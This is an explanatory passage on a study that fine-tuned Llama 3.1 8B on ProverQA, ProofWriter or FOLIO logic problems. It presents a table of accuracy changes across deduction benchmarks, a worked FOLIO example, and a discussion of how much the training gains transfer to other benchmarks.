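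Training on a generator's problems would be less of a worry if it improved deduction in general. Qi and colleagues tested this by training copies of Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, on ProverQA-style problems, on ProofWriter or on FOLIO. They then compared each copy's accuracy with the original model's. The table shows the original accuracy and the change in percentage points:

| Test set | Original (%) | Trained on ProverQA | Trained on ProofWriter | Trained on FOLIO |
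|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, easy | 75.6 | +21.4 | −31.0 | −22.4 |
| ProverQA, medium | 46.6 | +44.0 | +8.4 | −1.8 |
| ProverQA, hard | 33.6 | +34.6 | +13.6 | −2.6 |
| PrOntoQA | 79.6 | +8.8 | +12.4 | −16.2 |
| ProofWriter | 56.8 | +8.8 | +14.8 | −14.0 |
| FOLIO | 63.6 | +5.0 | −13.6 | +6.4 |

Training on ProverQA raised scores on all three other benchmarks, by 7.5 points on average. Training on ProofWriter lowered the average on other benchmarks by 2.0 points, and training on FOLIO lowered it by 11.4. The gains from ProverQA on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter are too large to be chance. Its 5-point gain on FOLIO is weaker evidence because it amounts to only seven questions if the test had 140, though training on FOLIO itself gained only nine.

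One FOLIO story shows the kind of improvement Qi and colleagues found. Its premises are that the footballer Robert Lewandowski left Bayern Munich and that a player who has left a team no longer plays for it. Before training on ProverQA, the model derived that he no longer played for Bayern but still answered Unknown to the conclusion that he did. After training, it correctly answered False.

FOLIO may have done poorly as training data because its problems come only with labels, while ProverQA's come with written reasoning steps. Its stories aren't necessarily worse. A model trained on FOLIO may learn to answer without working through the problem, which would hurt most on items that need a long proof. Adding human-written proofs like those in P-FOLIO to the training data would test this explanation.

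The trained model gained 21 to 44 points on ProverQA and 5 to 9 points on other benchmarks, so some of its improvement transferred, but most was probably specific to the way ProverQA builds and words its problems. If a developer has trained a model on problems like a benchmark's, the model's gain on a different benchmark is a better estimate of how much its deduction has improved.
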